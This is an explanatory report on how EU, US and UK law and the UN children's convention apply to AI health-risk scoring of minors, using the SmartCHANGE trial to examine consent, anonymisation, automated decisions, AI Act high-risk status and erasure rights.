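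When Sabbadini and colleagues wrote this in February 2024, a case on the same question was under appeal. The Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority, had collected comments from people affected by a bank's collapse. It replaced their names with codes and sent some comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key that matched codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor reprimanded the board for not telling people that Deloitte would receive their data. The EU's General Court sided with the board in 2023 because the supervisor had not checked whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

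The Court of Justice ruled on the appeal, *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025. It agreed that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. However, it set aside the lower court's judgment because the duty to disclose who will receive people's data applies from the moment of collection and depends on whether the collector can identify those people. The board could identify them, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient.

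Under the ruling, the same coded fitness records from SmartCHANGE could be personal data in Slovenia, where someone holds the key, and anonymous at a Swiss university with no realistic way to identify the pupils. The Slovenian holder would still have to follow the rules on telling families who receives the records. The ruling gives some support to the project's approach, but each partner must still check whether it could identify the pupils, because a 13-year-old who is 1.95 metres tall may be recognisable to anyone from her town, even without her name.

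### The trial registry's promise

The public summary of SmartCHANGE's trial on ISRCTN tells families that there may be privacy concerns, "although all information will be anonymized". The data can't be anonymized while the trial is running, because the app has to send messages to a particular child and the nurse has to open that child's results. Sabbadini and colleagues correctly describe the trial data as "clearly personal – and sensitive".

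The registry's later entry on data sharing may explain this, because it refers to anonymising the dataset that the researchers will generate and analyse, which may be possible after the last appointment. The summary is still misleading, because a parent who believes the data are already anonymous has no reason to ask for a copy or for deletion. Anonymising the data also has a disadvantage for the child, because nobody can then identify her record to remove it.

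### Automatic messages

The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Its preamble adds that such decisions should not concern a child. Regulators read this as strong discouragement but not an absolute ban, because the binding article does not mention children. When the decision uses health data, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

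SmartCHANGE's app selects which families to advise to see a professional, without a human check. The argument that this selection has a significant effect is stronger for children with low scores, who are left to use the app alone, because any of them who need help are in effect not offered it. For families who are advised to book an appointment, the effect may seem too minor to count as significant.

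Having a nurse make the final decision does not necessarily avoid the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply if a nurse always followed a child's health score, though no ruling has addressed this.

### Impact assessments and erasure

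An organisation has to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. EU regulators list nine signs of high risk and generally expect an assessment when two are present. This tool has at least four, because it scores people, uses sensitive data, involves children and applies new technology, so the trial itself should have an assessment. Sabbadini and colleagues supply a template but leave partners to ask their own data protection officers whether they need to do an assessment.

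The girl can ask the organisation to erase her data if she withdraws the consent it relied on. The GDPR also gives her a specific right to have data erased if an online service collected it when she was a child, and she keeps that right as an adult. But researchers can refuse if deletion would seriously damage the study, and national laws often require clinics to keep medical records for years.

Sabbadini and colleagues explain that training does not copy records into a model, but that an attacker with access to the model's weights could partly reconstruct them. An attacker might also work out whether a particular child was in the training data. SmartCHANGE plans to reduce this risk by removing unusual records and accepting queries only from verified users. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that whether a trained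 model is anonymous must be judged case by case. The girl therefore has a clear claim to have her record deleted, but it is uncertain whether she has a right to have the model retrained without it.

### When the tool is high-risk

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems and include requirements on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, describes two ways for a system to qualify as high-risk.

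The first route is through product safety law, under which an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an independent safety assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, covers software for predicting and preventing disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs an independent assessment. A dashboard that helps a nurse choose how to lower a child's risk of heart disease would probably be high-risk, while an app that only encourages exercise would not be a medical device.

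Sabbadini and colleagues treated SmartCHANGE as not high-risk unless the partners later had it certified as a medical device. That may work for a research trial, but the legal test is the tool's intended purpose and whether the law requires an independent assessment. A company that sold the dashboard to clinics couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by never applying for certification.

The second way depends on how people use the system. Annex III of the Act lists AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. If a public school health service used the score to decide which pupils could see a nurse, the tool might be high-risk even if it was not a medical device. Annex III also covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

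Under the EU AI Act, the makers of a high-risk system must consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. But the Act's right to an explanation of a decision covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so a child whose score comes from a medical device outside that list would have to rely on the GDPR for an explanation.

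### The exemption for hospital-made devices

Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation allows hospitals and similar institutions to make devices for their own patients without the usual certification. The devices must still meet the regulation's basic safety requirements, and the institution must show that no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs as well. It can't transfer the device to another legal entity. Because such a device needs no independent assessment, it also appears to fall outside the AI Act's product route.

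Sabbadini and colleagues recommend this exemption for SmartCHANGE and ask each trial site to confirm that it is a health institution. The ban on transfers is a bigger difficulty, because research institutes and universities in several countries built the tool and different organisations use it, including one outside the EU, in Taiwan. The rules for clinical investigations (trials of medical devices) seem to fit better and contain specific protections for minors.

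### The dates that moved

The AI Act's high-risk rules were supposed to apply by now to the uses listed in Annex III. The European Parliament approved a delay in June 2026, and it became law in July through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
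|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason was that the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI by October 2026. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only provided more time.

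Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a company first sells a medical-device version of the tool in July 2028, the high-risk rules won't apply until it significantly changes the design, and it could keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include those made for public school health services, must still comply by August 2030.

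An amendment now allows developers and users of AI to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias, even if the system is not high-risk. They must delete the data afterwards. This could make it easier to check whether a risk score works equally well for different groups of children.

The omnibus left medical devices under the AI Act's full high-risk rules, but a separate reform of medical device law, which the European Commission (2025) proposed in December 2025, could change that. The reform would move devices to the part of the Act where most duties do not apply directly, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The association of Germany's TÜV testing companies warned against this in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), though its members have a commercial interest in testing. As of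 25 November 2026, the European Parliament planned to vote on the reform in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

### Health records shared across Europe

The European Health Data Space, an EU law in force since March 2025, will make health records available for research and policy, mostly from March 2029. It covers data from medical devices and wellness apps as well as doctors' records, so it could include data from both parts of a tool like SmartCHANGE. Researchers will need a permit and work in secure systems. The law forbids using the data to exclude people from insurance or to make decisions about job offers.

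People's data are included unless they opt out. They can opt out at any time without giving a reason, but this does not affect permits that the authorities have already approved. Countries can override an opt-out for some important public purposes. The law sets no age at which children can opt out without their parents. People can also ask not to be told about significant health findings that researchers make in their data, which is a form of the right not to know.

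### American law depends on who runs the app

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It would normally apply if the girl's hospital provided the app, but not if her father downloaded it from an app store. Washington State's My Health My Data Act fills part of this gap and covers health information that a company infers from other data.

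Under HIPAA, a parent can usually see a child's records. The main exception is care that the child can consent to alone under state law. For such care, state law may allow or forbid telling the parents, and if it does neither, the health professional can decide. A professional can also refuse access if they reasonably believe a parent is abusing or endangering the child.

In Washington, a 13-year-old can consent to outpatient mental health treatment. California allows this from age 12 if the child is mature enough, while Idaho has required a parent's consent for nearly all care since 2024. Laws that let minors consent mostly cover mental health, sexual health and drug use, so a parent would normally decide whether a child gets a heart disease risk score. It is less clear who decides for a depression risk score, because these laws concern treatment, and a prediction about a healthy child may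 not count as treatment.

The US federal rule on children's online privacy, COPPA, protects only children under 13, so it doesn't cover teenagers. A commercial app would need a parent's verified consent to collect an eight-year-old's data. Under amendments with a compliance deadline of April 2026, companies need separate parental consent to share a child's data with others unless sharing it is integral to the service. They also can't keep the data indefinitely.

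A risk score held by a school nurse is usually part of the student's education record. FERPA, the federal law on school records, lets parents inspect that record until the student turns 18, even if a clinic could have kept the same result private.

US law only partly protects people from insurers' use of health predictions. The Affordable Care Act stops health insurers from charging individuals more because of their health. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information, which includes family history. GINA does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, and a score based on blood pressure and sleep is not genetic information. In many states, a life insurer could therefore ask a 25-year-old about a prediction made when she was 13.

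### Britain's competence test and the Children's Code

In England and Wales, a child under 16 can consent to medical care if they have enough understanding and intelligence to grasp what it involves. This is called Gillick competence, after a 1985 House of Lords case about contraception. Competence depends on the decision as well as the child. A 13-year-old might understand a blood pressure check but not what it means to have a 12% risk of heart disease by 65. A nurse would therefore have to explain the score before judging whether the child could consent to being scored.

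The Children's Code, which the UK's data protection regulator introduced in 2020, applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use. It requires high privacy settings by default and generally requires profiling to be off unless there is a compelling reason for it. If a parent can monitor the child through the app, the child must see an obvious sign of this. The code covers general fitness and wellbeing apps but not online preventive services such as health screening. A company whose app offers both exercise goals and a health risk score could therefore argue that the code applies only to the goals, even though the score is more sensitive.

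British insurers follow a code that limits their use of predictive genetic tests. As in America, this protection does not cover AI scores based on ordinary health data.

### What the UN Convention adds

Three articles of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child apply to the whole process of using a predictive health tool on a minor. Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration. Article 12 gives her the right to express her views and have adults weigh them according to her age and maturity. Article 16 protects her from arbitrary interference with her privacy.

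The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children the right to be heard in decisions that affect them, but not to veto those decisions, and it sets no age for medical decisions. Its articles can conflict, for instance when keeping a suicide risk private would put the child in danger. The United States has not ratified the Convention. Scotland made it part of domestic law in 2024, but courts in England can't enforce it directly.

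### The parent agrees and the child refuses

The law is clearest about research. In an EU clinical investigation, researchers must respect the refusal of a minor who can understand the information and form an opinion. Dutch law requires both the child's and the parents' consent for medical research from ages 12 to 15, so the girl in Amsterdam could stay out of the trial. Under US federal rules, researchers must usually respect a refusal if the ethics board has decided that children of her age can assent. The board can make an exception if the study offers an important health benefit available only through the research.

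Consent rules for ordinary care vary more between countries. In the Netherlands a 13-year-old must normally agree to care, and in Finland a mature child can refuse it. In most American states the parent decides. English courts have held that a parent's consent can authorise treatment even if a competent child refuses, but lawyers dispute how far this still applies. Those cases involved serious illness, and it would be hard to justify overriding a child's refusal just to calculate their risk of a disease they might develop fifty years later.

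These rules cover treating or studying a child in person. A clinic that already holds her records could run the model without touching her or asking her anything. If the clinic relied on the GDPR's care exception, neither her refusal nor her mother's agreement would decide whether it could do so. In some cases she could object to the processing, but the GDPR sets no age at which she can do this herself.

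### The child wants the result kept from a parent

In Finland, a minor who is mature enough to decide about her care can forbid staff to tell her parents about it. In England, a competent child has a right to confidentiality, but a professional can break it to prevent serious harm. A Dutch professional can withhold information from parents if sharing it would be incompatible with good care, but this is difficult when the child is 13 because the parents usually need information to give their own consent. In the United States, whether parents can be told depends on the state, on who consented and on whether a clinic or a school holds the record.

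Under data protection law, the right to see the data belongs to the child, but a parent often exercises it for her. The GDPR does not specify whose wishes should prevail when an older child objects.

These rules are of little use if the app automatically sends the result to the family's phone before a nurse can judge whether the child is competent and ask whom they want to tell. A score like IDEA's can reveal that a child has reported abuse, so the designers would have to hold back the message until a professional had spoken to the child.

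### A child enrolled at eight turns 18

A parent's consent to the use of a child's data does not expire when the child turns 18. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidance on online services, children who reach the age of digital consent can confirm, change or withdraw the consent their parent gave, but it remains valid if they do nothing. England's Generation Study uses the opposite default and withdraws young people if it can't reach them when they are about 16.

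The rules for active participants are stricter. In an EU clinical investigation, a minor who reaches the legal age of consent must give her own consent before she can continue. US research rules also generally require new consent at adulthood if a study is still collecting or analysing identifiable data, though an ethics board can waive this. Neither rule requires anyone to trace a participant whose study ended years earlier.

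That will be the usual situation for SmartCHANGE, which is due to end in April 2027. An eight-year-old who joined in 2025 will turn 18 in about 2035. She can then ask the clinic to delete her identifiable record, though it may have a legal duty to keep it. She can't withdraw her data from a truly anonymous dataset. If her data was used to train a model, the law is unsettled on whether she can have it removed.

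She also needs to know that the data exist. Organisations must tell people how they use their data, but when she was eight, that information probably went to her parents. No general rule in the EU, Britain or the United States requires anyone to write to her at 18 to say that a model once predicted her health.
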